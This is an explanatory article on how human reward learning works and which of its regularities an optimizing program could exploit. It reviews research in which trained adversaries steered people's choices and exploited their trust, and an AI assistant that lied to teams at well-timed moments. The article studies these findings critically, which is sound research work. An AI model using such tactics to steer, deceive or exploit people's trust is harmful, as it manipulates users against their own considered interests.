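# Weaknesses in human learning that an optimizing AI could find and exploit

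## How people learn from reward, and what counts as a weakness

Through reward learning, people and other animals come to repeat actions that turned out well and drop those that turned out badly. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century. Since the 1980s they have shared much of their mathematics with computer scientists, who use similar formulas to train machines.

Much of what people see on a phone or computer now comes from an optimizer, a system trained or tuned to maximize a measured quantity such as clicks, time spent or approval ratings. An optimizer often controls which outcome follows which action, and when. If people learn from outcomes in regular ways, the optimizer may be able to use some of those regularities to steer people against what they would want on reflection. A learning vulnerability is a regularity that can be used this way.

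### The basic learning rule

The simplest account of reward learning compares the reward a person received with the reward the person expected. The difference is the reward prediction error. After each experience the person revises the expectation by some fraction of the error, and that fraction is the learning rate:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward − old expectation)

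Suppose a commuter opens a video app on the train and could score their enjoyment of each visit from 0 to 10. The commuter at first expects a 4 and has a learning rate of 0.5.

| Morning | Expected | Received | Prediction error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | 8 | +4 | 6 |
| Tuesday | 6 | 8 | +2 | 7 |
| Wednesday | 7 | 1 | −6 | 4 |

The commuter's expectation rose half as much on Tuesday as on Monday, although the score was 8 both days, because the second 8 was less of a surprise. One bad morning then erased both gains. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expectation would have moved to 4.4, then 4.76, then about 4.38, so a slower learner would have ended the same three mornings with a slightly better opinion of the app than before.

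If every visit had scored 8, the expectation would have gradually risen towards 8 and the error would have shrunk towards zero. The commuter would still have enjoyed the visits but learned nothing more from them. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) gives the example of a soda machine. A buyer who pays the right money and gets the soda they expected still enjoys it, but has no reason to become more or less willing to use the machine.

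In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) described evidence of this arithmetic in the brain, using recordings from single neurons in the midbrains of awake monkeys. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger long associated with reward. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received fruit juice. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired the burst when the light came on and did not respond to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. The neurons thus appeared to signal the prediction error rather than the reward itself. Their firing rose when the outcome was better than expected, stayed the same when it was as expected, and fell when it was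 worse.

The rule only approximates how people choose. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted over time. The best model built on the classic rule predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, compared with 25% for guessing and 68.3% for a general-purpose neural network. Allowing any update formula within the classic model's structure raised its accuracy only to 60.8%, so the formula did not explain the gap. The classic model lacked a richer memory of past choices and rewards. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, found that across seven datasets covering 594 people, a fast working memory combined with a slow, habit-like process explained learning better than the classic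 rule did. Researchers still commonly use the rule's terms, including in most experiments on possible weaknesses in learning.

### Model-free learning, model-based learning and habit

Suppose the commuter opens the app to watch one comedian, and a friend mentions at breakfast that the comedian has left it.

A commuter who relies on model-based learning uses a mental model of the situation to work out what each action would lead to. Opening the app no longer leads to the comedian, so the commuter leaves the phone in their pocket that same morning.

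Model-free learning means learning to repeat what was rewarded, without representing why it was rewarded. The learner stores only a value, in this case that opening the app has been worth about 7. The friend's news does not change that value, which falls only as the commuter opens the app and finds it dull, perhaps over several mornings. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016) describes a trade-off in which looking up a stored value takes little computation, but the value cannot change until the learner has experienced the consequences. Redish calls "model-free" an unfortunate term, since the learner still needs some model of the world to recognise which situation it is in.

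A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers even when the person no longer wants its outcome. The commuter sits down and automatically opens the app despite the friend's news and, for some time, despite the dull mornings.

The standard test for habit is outcome devaluation, in which an experimenter makes an outcome worthless and sees whether the person or animal keeps acting to get it. For example, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then pairs the food with a drug that causes nausea. A rat that plans stops pressing. According to Redish, animals with limited training usually respond to the change, while animals with extended training often carry on as before.

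Many researchers treat habit and model-free learning as one thing. *Motivational control of habits* (2025), for instance, describes a widely used scheme that pairs "model-free" with "habitual". The commuter's first morning shows how easily the two blur together, since the model-free commuter and the habitual one both open the app. They come apart afterwards. Disappointment lowers a model-free value, because reward is the only thing that value tracks. A habit in the strict sense tracks repetition. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* (2024) writes habit as an update rule with no reward term in it at all. For the action just taken:

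new habit strength = old habit strength + learning rate × (1 − old habit strength)

If the commuter's habit strength starts at 0.5, again with a learning rate of 0.5, it rises to 0.75 on Monday, 0.88 on Tuesday and 0.94 on Wednesday. The habit grew stronger on Wednesday because the commuter opened the app, even though it was a bad morning and the expected enjoyment fell from 7 to 4.

Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested the distinction on about 210 people over several days of training. In one task they varied how valuable an option was and, separately, how often participants chose it. Value dominated later choices, but people also favoured options they had chosen more often, even after the analysis accounted for value. A second task offered no rewards, and repetition still shifted later choices slightly. In neither task did repetition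 change how much people said they liked the options. The same participants also completed four established tests, including the two-step task, a laboratory game used to measure model-free learning. Scores on the six tests were nearly unrelated, and the largest correlation among the choice-based measures was −0.09. Finding more model-free behaviour therefore does not show that habits are stronger, and laboratory tests of "habit" may not all measure the same thing.

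People often confuse compulsion with habit. A compulsion is repeated behaviour that a person has trouble stopping even though it harms them. Brushing one's teeth is a habit but not a compulsion. A compulsion can also involve a lot of planning. Redish points out that a person who robs a shop to pay for drugs is not following a well-practised routine. The commuter's app use would become a compulsion if they lost sleep or work because of it, tried to cut down, and kept failing.

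### Four conditions for a learning vulnerability

Every regularity in learning gives some influence to whoever controls the rewards, and teachers and parents rely on this daily. A regularity counts as a vulnerability when four conditions hold together:

- It is regular. The same treatment pushes most people, or a recognisable group of people, in the same direction.
- An observer can infer it from behaviour.
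- The system can reach it through something the system controls.
- Its use goes against what the person would endorse on reflection.

The experiment by Eckstein and colleagues is relevant to the first two. Their network predicted about two-thirds of the choices made by people outside its training data, using only records of which keys people had pressed and what they had won. Such a network is a learner model, a program fitted to people's past choices that predicts their next one. It does not need the correct psychological theory. Programs can now also turn such records into readable theories. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) reports on programs, found by an automated search, that describe how people played a four-option game of the same design. In one of these programs, the latest reward replaces the old value of the chosen option,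 which amounts to a learning rate of 1. Steering a choice takes more than predicting it, and neither study tried to steer anyone.

Which weaknesses a system can reach depends on what it controls. A video app controls which clip comes next, how long the wait is and when a notification arrives, but it has no access to the user's blood chemistry. A chatbot that talks with someone every evening also controls praise and attention, so it may reach weaknesses in the same person that the video app cannot.

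Endorsement is the hardest condition to establish because it cannot be determined from behaviour alone. Redish describes rats that would press a lever many more times for cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener, yet most chose saccharin when offered both at once. Regier and Redish (2015), in *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes*, report similar reversals in people, who may pay more for one option but pick the other when they see both side by side. They explain that a person has several decision systems, and that the way a choice is posed affects which one is used. Time spent in an app is a measure similar to lever-pressing. It records how long someone continues with a single option, and it can rise even when the person would prefer to do something else if given a plain choice.

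The same kind of reward can also serve a person's considered aims. Regier and Redish discuss an addiction treatment in which patients earn a chance at a prize for every drug-free urine sample. The probability of winning $100 was 0.4%, and that of winning anything above a dollar was under 7%. Such treatments reduce drug use more than an economist would expect from such small sums. Regier and Redish suspect that a concrete alternative to the drug prompts patients to deliberate, so the element of chance may not be why the treatment works. Still, the treatment shows that a lottery-like reward is not a vulnerability in itself, since these patients came to the clinic because they wanted to stop using drugs.

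None of the conditions requires intent, so a drug such as heroin can exploit a weakness in learning, and so can an optimizer. An optimizer can try several versions of a notification and keep the one that brings the most people back. If that version works because of a quirk of learning, the program has exploited the quirk, even if nothing in the program represents it as a weakness and nobody at the company recognizes it as one.

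A learning vulnerability works through repetition and changes what a person learns, such as an expectation or the strength of a habit, so its effect can outlast the treatment that produced it. This distinguishes it from a decision bias, which can affect a single choice and have no lasting effect. For example, a buyer may pay more for something because the seller first named a high price.

Unlike ordinary persuasion, a schedule of rewards gives people no claims or reasons to examine and reject. In experiments by Nebe and colleagues, repetition changed what people chose but not how much they said they liked the options, so participants had no changed opinion to examine. The distinction between reward and persuasion is less clear when a system also controls information. A person who plans carefully from false beliefs will plan badly, and whoever supplied those beliefs was persuading or deceiving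 them in the usual sense.

### The 2008 catalogue of failure points

The idea of cataloguing such weaknesses comes from research on addiction. In *A Unified Framework for Addiction* (2008), David Redish, Steve Jensen and Adam Johnson argued that each of the rival theories of addiction described a different way the same decision-making system can fail, and they listed ten such failures. Their "habit system" stores the values of actions, so in the terms used above it is closer to model-free learning than to habit in the strict sense.

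| Failure point | What goes wrong | Does it concern learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from bodily balance | The person acts to relieve a deficit, as in withdrawal | No |
| Shifted set point | The body comes to need the drug to feel normal | No |
| Reward-like signals | The drug produces pleasure directly | No, though it gives learning something to work on |
| Overvaluation in planning | The expected outcome looks better than it is | In part |
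| Faulty search | Planning follows wrong consequences or misses some | In part |
| Misclassified situations | The person takes one situation for another | Yes |
| Overvaluation in the habit system | The stored value of an action climbs too high | Yes |
| Imbalance between systems | Automatic control takes over from planning too readily | Yes |
| Over-fast discounting | Later consequences count for too little | No |
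| Changed learning rates | Expectations move too much or too little | Yes |

The last column shows whether each failure lies in how experience changes later behaviour. Two entries are mixed because people usually learn the beliefs they plan with. Redish gives the example of a teenager whose planning may be sound, but who starts smoking because they mistakenly believe it will look attractive.

Redish concludes that addiction is a symptom with many possible causes, and that the right treatment depends on which failure is active in a given person. Redish also argues that addiction doesn't require a drug. If the problem lies in the decision process, gambling can trigger addiction, and researchers now debate whether gaming and shopping can too.

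Most of the bodily weaknesses in the catalogue do not apply when an adaptive program replaces the drug. Neither does the mechanism in Redish's own 2004 model, in which a drug adds a dopamine signal that learning cannot cancel. A program acts through outcomes that people can learn to expect, and by the basic rule an expected outcome teaches nothing more. The program must therefore keep its rewards hard to predict, so that prediction errors continue, or exploit another weakness in the catalogue.

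A drug acts by the same chemistry in everyone, while a program can adjust to the individual, which matters because susceptibility varies. Redish describes an experiment by Jaffe and colleagues (2014) on blocking, in which an animal doesn't learn about a new cue because an older one already predicts the reward. All the rats showed blocking with food, and most showed it with nicotine. But the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine kept learning about new cues for it, as though the drug were always a surprise. Redish argues that identifying which failure is at work in an individual would take specially designed probe tests. A program that shows each user many variants and records every response collects much the same kind of data, even if nobody planned it as a test.

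A program can also change after a person changes their behavior. Alcohol stays the same when a drinker learns to avoid their old bar, but if someone switches off notifications, a retrained program may reach them another way. In one respect the program is easier to deal with than the drug, because its operator can log every outcome it delivered and withdraw a feature overnight.

### Four levels of evidence

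A weakness may be well established in rats and never have been observed in anyone using a computer. A single scale keeps such cases apart:

- Level 1: theory or animal work.
- Level 2: a controlled human experiment.
- Level 3: an optimizer produced the effect in people in an experiment.
- Level 4: a deployed system was shown to have found the weakness, at its users' expense.

The levels measure how close the evidence comes to the claim that optimizers exploit people, not how solid each study is. A level 1 finding can be far better replicated than a level 2 finding. The monkey recordings that Schultz and colleagues interpreted belong at level 1. The repetition effect that Nebe and colleagues found belongs at level 2 because the experimenters decided how often each option came up. It would belong at level 3 if a program had learned such a treatment in training.

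Level 4 requires evidence that the system's own optimization led it to the weakness, and that its users ended up with something they would not have endorsed. A slot machine whose designers chose its payout schedule by hand does not meet this standard, even if it does its players serious harm, because the designers knew what they were building and the machine did not find the weakness itself.

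## How a program can find weaknesses nobody told it about

An optimizer that keeps whatever raises its score may find a human weakness by search alone. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested this by training programs to steer volunteers in three simple games. Their results reach level 3 on the evidence scale because a program worked out each treatment.

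Researchers call such a program an adversary. It controls one part of a game, such as which choices earn a reward, and scores whenever the player takes the action the researchers picked in advance.

### Practising on a learner model

The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well. This takes a lot of practice. For the first game, Dezfouli and colleagues compared 18 training settings at nine points in training and scored each of the resulting 162 versions over 2,000 sessions of 100 choices, or 324,000 sessions in total. They paid each participant a flat fee of 40 cents, so hiring people for the scoring alone would have cost about $130,000, and the training would have needed many more sessions.

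They avoided this by letting the adversary practise on a learner model. The method has four steps:

1. Record people playing the game with no adversary present, and fit a recurrent neural network to their choices. A recurrent network carries an internal state, a short list of numbers that summarises the session so far, from one choice to the next. After each choice it takes in what the person did, what reward followed and what is now on the screen. It then updates its state and outputs a probability for each possible next action. Fitting adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to what people actually did.
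2. Freeze the network. Its state still changes during a session, so it goes on reacting to rewards roughly as a person would, but it cannot learn to resist the adversary.
3. Train the adversary against the frozen network. On each trial the adversary reads the network's internal state and sets the next reward or the next picture. Training maximizes its total score over the whole session, so it can learn to give something up early in order to gain more later.
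4. Put the finished adversary in front of new people. The network no longer makes choices. It takes in each person's real choices and rewards, and the adversary reads its state as an estimate of what that person is likely to do next.

Dezfouli and colleagues gave the adversary no psychological theory. All its information about people came from the network, which had only 3 to 10 units, depending on the game. In *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019), Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues had argued for such networks on the grounds that popular models of decision-making build in specific assumptions about learning and may therefore miss part of what people do. They fitted networks to the choices of 101 people, about two-thirds of whom had depression or bipolar disorder.

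### Steering a choice between two squares

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) is the source of the first game. A person chooses between a left and a right square 100 times. After each choice, a smiley face means a one-cent reward and a sad face means no reward. The person never learns whether the other square would have paid.

Before each choice, the adversary assigned a reward to the left square, the right square, both or neither. The goal was to make the person choose one side, the target, as often as possible. Always rewarding the target and never the other side would have made this trivial, so the rules required exactly 25 rewards on each side. Once a side had 25, the software blocked further rewards there. If the adversary held rewards back for too long, the software placed them on all the remaining trials.

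The two sides therefore offered the same number of rewards. A person would collect 25 by always choosing left or always choosing right, and would average 25 by flipping a coin on each choice.

Dezfouli and colleagues first tried the method on Q-learners, which they fully understood. A Q-learner is a textbook program that applies the basic learning rule to each option separately and tends to pick the option with the higher expectation. They fitted a network to the choices of 1,000 simulated Q-learners and trained an adversary on that network. The adversary got the network to choose the target 73.8% of the time, and actual Q-learners 73.4% of the time. It had no access to the Q-learners' formula, so an imitation built from their behaviour was enough to exploit them.

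The researchers then fitted a network to choices that 484 people had made in the same game and trained a second adversary on that network. They recruited 157 new people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These people chose the target 70% of the time.

The main tactic relied on people seeing only the outcomes of their own choices. By the basic rule, an expectation changes only when the person receives an outcome, so a reward on the side they did not choose teaches them nothing. The adversary put the target's rewards on trials when the person was likely to choose it, and the other side's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that side. Someone who picks the other side on 30 of 100 trials would find seven or eight of its 25 rewards if these were placed at random. If most of them fall on the remaining 70 trials instead, the person reasonably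 concludes that this side rarely gives a reward.

In simulated sessions, the adversary often began by rewarding the target option on every trial. Once the simulated player was consistently choosing it, the adversary used up the other option's rewards on trials where the player wouldn't see them. It also started rewarding the target only some of the time, which barely changed the player's choices and saved rewards for later. When the player switched to the other option, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often until the player came back.

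One simulated player tended to alternate between sides. After trying the non-target side and finding nothing, this player usually returned to the target on the next trial. The adversary repeatedly placed a reward on the non-target side on that next trial, so the player kept missing the reward. Dezfouli and colleagues drew these examples from individual simulations, so the examples show what the adversary could do, but not how often it used each tactic on real people.

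### Steering by timing and by trust

In the second game, people saw a series of 350 pictures. They had to press the space bar for a common picture, such as an orange circle, and hold back for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. One picture in ten was rare. The adversary controlled only the order of the pictures, not any rewards, and it tried to cause as many mistakes as possible.

This adversary also received no information about the individual player, only the trial number and how many pictures of each kind it had already used. Dezfouli and colleagues trained it on a network fitted to data from 770 people who had seen the pictures in random order, and tested it on 139 others. Those 139 made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 under random order, an increase of about 23%. The analysis excluded people who made 32 or more errors.

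People in the original data more often failed to hold back late in the session, so the adversary moved rare pictures towards the end. It did not put them all there, probably because a run of rare pictures would have kept people alert. This is a weaker example of a learning vulnerability than the two-square game, because the extra errors may come from tiredness or lapses of attention rather than anything people had learned. But it does show that a program can find a weakness shared by a group without observing the person it is acting on.

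The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money, worth a cent each, and could send any part of them to the adversary. The researchers tripled that amount, and the adversary returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount and kept the rest. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to data from 232 people whose partner had repaid at random. These people generally sent more after a generous repayment, so repaying cost the adversary money in that round but could bring in more later.

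One adversary was trained to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds and tested on 209 people. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply. If someone sent only about a fifth of their money in an early round, it returned up to 75%, which encouraged them to send more. In the last round, when repaying could no longer increase its earnings, it returned nothing. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Confidence tricksters use much the same scheme, but the program learned it by practising on a network of three units, without anyone describing it.

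A second adversary, tested on 155 people, had the opposite aim of ending the game with equal earnings on both sides. If a person sends *x* units and receives *r* back, the person ends the round with 20 − *x* + *r* and the adversary with 3*x* − *r*. These are equal when

*r* = 2*x* − 10

For a fair split, someone who sends 10 units should get back 10 of the resulting 30, and this adversary did return about 30% in such cases. If someone sends fewer than 5 units, no repayment can make the round fair, because they have more than the adversary even if they get nothing back. The adversary also repaid generously early on, so that people would send amounts large enough to split evenly. It left a smaller gap between the two players than either the profit-seeking adversary or random repayment did.

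The two adversaries used the same method to maximize different quantities. Both began by building trust, so someone who saw only the first few rounds might have struggled to tell them apart. The trust game also comes closest of the three to meeting the condition that people would not endorse the result, since the profit-seeking adversary took money that its partners had sent because of its earlier generosity.

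Other researchers have used the same approach to benefit the players. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) describes a program that practised on networks imitating people in an investment game, to find the rules that would win the most votes. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues used imitation players to train a program to hand out a shared resource. The program was trained to raise the players' total return, which depended on people continuing to give something back.

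### Why adversaries did not transfer

Researchers often model people as Q-learners. If people learned as Q-learners do, an adversary trained on one should work about equally well on the other. To test this, Dezfouli and colleagues swapped the two adversaries from the two-square game. All the figures below come from simulated players, and an adversary with no effect would score 50%.

| What the adversary practised on | Target choices by a simulated Q-learner | Target choices by a simulated person |
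|---|---|---|
| A network fitted to Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| A network fitted to people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Each adversary lost most of its effect when used against the other's learner. Against Q-learners, the successful adversary placed a few rewards on the target in the first half and none on the other side, which kept the chance of a target choice at around 70 to 80%. Towards the end, it used up the other side's rewards and rewarded the target more often to offset any that the Q-learner found. The adversary for people relied more on predicting the next choice. The trick it used on the alternating player would probably fail on a standard Q-learner, which has no tendency to switch back and forth. An unrewarded choice slightly lowers the Q-learner's expectation for that side, but not enough for the adversary to safely hide a reward there on the next trial.

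The textbook model therefore misses features of human choice that an adversary can use. Eckstein and colleagues found that a neural network predicted people's choices in their four-option game better than the best classic model did, by just under eight percentage points. In the two-square game, the adversary had about 18 points less influence when it practised on Q-learners instead of human data. The tasks differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a model that predicts people fairly well may still be a poor guide to how far someone can steer them. A company that tested a new feature only on simulated users built from the textbook rule might find it harmless when it was not.

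The comparison is limited because the Q-learners all used one set of parameters, which Dezfouli and colleagues took from Dan and Loewenstein. Those values may explain some of the failure to transfer, and a richer model built on the same rule might have matched people's behavior more closely.

Dan and Loewenstein had found the same dependence on the right model in their own simulations. They began with a common-sense plan that puts all the target's rewards at the start and all the other side's rewards at the end. With this plan, a Q-learner chose the target 55% of the time. A plan optimized for Q-learners raised this to 64%, or 70% if it could adapt to the player's choices. Plans optimized for CATIE, a rival model of choice, did slightly worse on the Q-learner than the common-sense plan, at 53%, or 52% with adaptation.

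### What human designers achieved

Dan and Loewenstein created the two-square game for a public contest, the Choice Engineering Competition. They wanted to know whether designers who used mathematical models of choice ("choice engineers") could influence people better than designers who relied on psychologists' existing rules of thumb ("choice architects"). Their everyday example was a seminar organizer who knows which guest lectures will be interesting and must spread them over the year to keep students coming.

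Entrants could submit a fixed schedule, which gave every participant the same sequence of rewards, or a program that reacted to each participant's choices. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules satisfy the rule of 25 rewards on each side, far too many to try on people. The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people from Mechanical Turk and assigned more participants to the entries that were doing well.

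The winner was a hand-written rule called RaCaS, for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the rule, which is based on the idea that people like to find patterns and dislike losing them. *Behind RaCaS*, a first-person account by one of the designers, traces the idea to informal tests in their laboratory, where colleagues who clicked through hundreds of trials kept saying they had worked out the logic of the game.

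RaCaS rewards clicks on the target side at regular intervals that gradually lengthen. For the first 11 trials, it rewards every second click on the target. It then moves to every third click, then every fourth, then every fifth, and makes rewards more frequent again late in the session. If the person tries the other side, the pattern stops and resumes only after they have returned to the target for a while. After ten unrewarded clicks in a row, RaCaS returns to an easier version of the pattern.

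The other side gives a reward only when the target is also about to give one, or at the end of the session. A person who has been counting clicks and expects a reward on the next one is unlikely to switch then. The designers had therefore found the adversary's main tactic on their own, which was to put the other side's rewards where the person would not see them.

The 262 people who played against RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. Its designers entered two nearly identical versions, which scored 70.4% and 69.2%, and both beat every other entry. The same team's best fixed schedule scored about 64%, roughly the same as the winning fixed schedule. Reacting to individual players therefore seems to have added about six percentage points, although RaCaS was also based on a different idea from the team's fixed schedule.

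It is less clear that the pattern itself attracted people. Because RaCaS hid the other side's rewards, the target side was more rewarding in the participants' experience, yielding on average about three-quarters of the rewards they found. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that this probably strengthened the preference. They also say they cannot separate a liking for predictability from a liking for control or a dislike of risk. A cleaner test would hide the same number of rewards but deliver the target's rewards at irregular intervals.

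Steering cost the participants a little money. Those who made 40 to 60% of their choices on the target found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6, a difference of about three and a half cents. Overall, RaCaS players earned about what they would have earned by choosing at random.

The trained adversary's 70% and RaCaS's 69.8% are almost identical, but they come from different teams, and neither tested both programs on the same participants. The game, the pay and the recruiting website were the same, so a large difference between the programs is unlikely, but these results can't show whether they are equally effective or which one is better.

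The adversary's strategy in this game was not beyond human understanding, since skilled designers who watched a few colleagues play came up with one about as effective. The optimizer reduces how much insight the job requires. The RaCaS team needed a good idea about human motivation, several rounds of testing and a program written for one game. Dezfouli and colleagues needed records of people playing, and they applied essentially the same procedure to a reward game, a reaction game and a game of trust. A company that already keeps such records could run the procedure without employing anyone who knows what the weakness is.

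The similar scores may also not be the best possible. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues made several design decisions arbitrarily and expect that tuning would improve their rule. The adversary was trained only against a ten-unit network fitted to 484 people.

People devised RaCaS, so it belongs at level 2 on the evidence scale, one level below the trained adversary, although the two had effects of about the same size.

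### A learned attack on a team's trust

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, applied a similar method to groups. They put 75 university students in teams of three, and each team answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After everyone had answered a question, the students discussed it and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever answered correctly, so learning whom to trust raised its score.

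For the first ten rounds the assistant was honest and had an accuracy of 75%. In each of the other 15 it chose whether to answer correctly, aiming to lower the team's score. When it lied, it agreed with the student who had been most accurate so far, provided that student was also wrong. It would have lost the trust it depended on if it had lied too often, so it used a model of trust to plan ahead.

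For 12 of the teams, this was a textbook model in which trust depends on counts of right and wrong answers. Its average value is:

expected trust = (1 + *a* × right answers) ÷ (2 + *a* × right answers + *b* × wrong answers)

The weights *a* and *b* describe how strongly a person reacts to success and failure. If both are 1, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has an expected trust of 0.75, and three more wrong answers reduce it to 0.6. The model then scales the trust a person places in each team member so that the total is 1. For the other 13 teams, the attacker used a small neural network trained on recorded games to predict how people hand out points based on who was right in the last five rounds.

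The attacker with the neural network lowered scores significantly compared with the honest rounds. The attacker with the textbook model did less damage, and the drop it caused was small enough to be chance (p = 0.12). Students gave fewer points to the assistant's answers as its mistakes accumulated, but by then their teams had already lost points. As in the two-square game, a model fitted to behaviour was a better basis for exploiting people than a standard theory.

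Some of the advantage may have other causes. The two attackers had different scoring formulas, and one planned five rounds ahead while the other planned for the whole game. The study also had no assistant that lied equally often but at random moments, so it is hard to separate the harm done by well-timed lies from the harm that any unreliable assistant would cause. The attacker did not learn to earn the team's initial trust, because the researchers had programmed the ten honest rounds.

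The experiment also involved ordinary deception, since a wrong answer is a false claim that a student could in principle check. Learning played a part because earlier outcomes had built up the students' trust, which made them less likely to check.

### Small stakes, short sessions and imperfect models

All these effects appeared in conditions where people could easily resist being steered but gained little by doing so. In the two-square game, a reward was worth one cent and the two sides paid equally well overall, so people had little reason to think hard about which one to choose. They might choose more carefully if a wrong choice could lose them an evening or a week's wages. It is unclear whether higher stakes would protect them, since gamblers lose large sums.

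Each session lasted only minutes, and none of the experiments measured whether the preference lasted after the game ended, so a person who chose the left square 70 times may have had no lasting preference. But a commercial system has months, and it doesn't have to reward the alternatives equally.

Participants could also choose only between two squares, and the adversary controlled the rewards for both. Someone using an app can put the phone down, call a friend or switch to a competitor, and the app doesn't control the rewards for doing any of these. Musaffar and colleagues doubt that their attack would work well outside the laboratory. The attack required feedback on who was right after every round, and people there often learn this late or never.

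Another problem is that the network learns from ordinary play, but a successful adversary pushes players into situations that ordinary play rarely produces. The network's predictions in those situations are partly guesswork, so the adversary may exploit a quirk of the network that people do not share. The human-trained adversary steered its network 76.4% of the time but real people only 70%, and the trust-game adversaries also did slightly worse on people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the groups of participants may explain part of this gap. They had kept their networks small to limit errors in unfamiliar situations. Larger general simulators do not necessarily avoid such errors. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that one called Centaur did not behave like people in a game where the better option changed halfway through.

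The obvious remedy is to record how people respond to the adversary, refit the network to those responses and train the adversary again. Dezfouli and colleagues expect that repeating this process would often work, but they did not test it. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* describes a similar loop, and *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Koster and colleagues, carried out part of it. Of the 573 games used to fit its imitation players, 234 came from people playing under a previously trained program. A commercial service that regularly retrains on its own usage logs does something similar by default, because the logs record how users responded to the previous version.

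## Unpredictable rewards and the dopamine prediction error

In simulated runs of the two-square game, the trained adversary kept players choosing the target while rewarding only some of their choices. A stronger claim, popular in accounts of gambling and social media, is that unpredictable rewards are addictive because they keep dopamine firing. A typical version appeared alongside Kurtzman's *Less Experience Leads to Faster Neural Adaptation* (2026), a news article about a mouse experiment that involved neither gambling nor notifications. In that version, gambling and notifications are addictive because their rewards are unpredictable and spaced out, which keeps the dopamine system sensitive.

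A reward schedule is the rule that decides when, and after which actions, rewards arrive. A slot machine uses a variable-ratio schedule, in which a win comes after an unpredictable number of plays, so playing faster brings more wins per hour. Checking for messages is closer to a variable-interval schedule, in which a reward becomes available after an unpredictable time and the next check collects it, so checking more often brings no extra messages. If messages arrive at random, one every half hour on average, a person who checks hourly finds something on 86% of checks, and a person who checks every five minutes on only 15%. Frequent checking therefore lowers the share of checks that are rewarded, even if the app does nothing to ration messages.

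### Why lasting surprise does not raise an expectation

Suppose an app gives a reward worth 1 on a random half of visits and nothing on the others. By the basic learning rule, the expectation settles around 0.5. A rewarded visit then produces an error of +0.5 and an unrewarded one an error of −0.5. These errors never die away, so the popular claim is right that surprise continues. But they cancel out:

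0.5 × (+0.5) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0

If a lucky run lifts the expectation to 0.6, the errors become +0.4 and −0.6, which average −0.1 and pull the expectation back down. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expectation mostly stays between about 0.4 and 0.6 and does not tend to climb. An app that gave a reward of 0.5 on every visit would eventually produce the same expectation and no surprise. The expectation would settle higher only if the person learned more from good surprises than from bad ones.

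Nor does steering require surprise, since RaCaS worked with a regular pattern that players could count out.

Unpredictability might still matter by holding attention. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) describes two conflicting theories of attention. In one, attention to a cue grows while its consequences remain uncertain, so a person would quickly learn anything new about an unpredictable notification. In the other, attention goes to cues that have proved reliable, so a predictable notification would get more attention.

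### Persistence after the rewards stop

Extinction is the decline of a learned action once its rewards stop. People and animals usually take longer to give up an action that was rewarded only some of the time than one that was rewarded every time. In *Effect of different percentages of money reward on extinction of a lever pulling response*, Lewis and Duncan (1956) found that people whom a gambling machine had paid less often generally kept pulling its lever for longer after the payouts ended.

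The basic rule predicts the opposite, because with a learning rate of 0.1, an expectation of 1 takes 22 unrewarded trials to fall below 0.1, while an expectation of 0.5 takes only 16. A likelier explanation is that people first have to notice that the rewards have stopped. If every play used to pay, a single miss is a clear sign. If half the plays paid, five misses in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If one play in ten paid, ten misses in a row would happen 35% of the time, so the player would have little reason to think the machine had stopped paying.

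The effect is also less dependable than textbooks suggest. Svartdal (2000), in *Persistence during extinction*, reported both the usual result and its reverse when people learned two schedules side by side.

Giving up on a reward doesn't erase what a person learned about it. *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007) starts from the observation that a learned association returns quickly after extinction, so extinction must involve something other than unlearning. An optimizer that has made its rewards less frequent could benefit because people would be slow to notice that the app had become worthless to them, and because those who left would be easier to win back than new users would be to recruit. Both could happen even if people valued the app no more than they would with steady rewards.

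### The wish to find out

People may also value finding out what they will get, separately from the reward itself. Shen, Fishbach and Hsee (2015), in *The Motivating-Uncertainty Effect*, asked students to drink a large amount of water in two minutes. Of those offered either $1 or $2, decided by chance, 70% finished, compared with 43% of those offered a certain $2, even though the uncertain prize was worth less on average. In their experiments, the effect appeared only when people focused on pursuing the reward, not when they focused on the reward itself.

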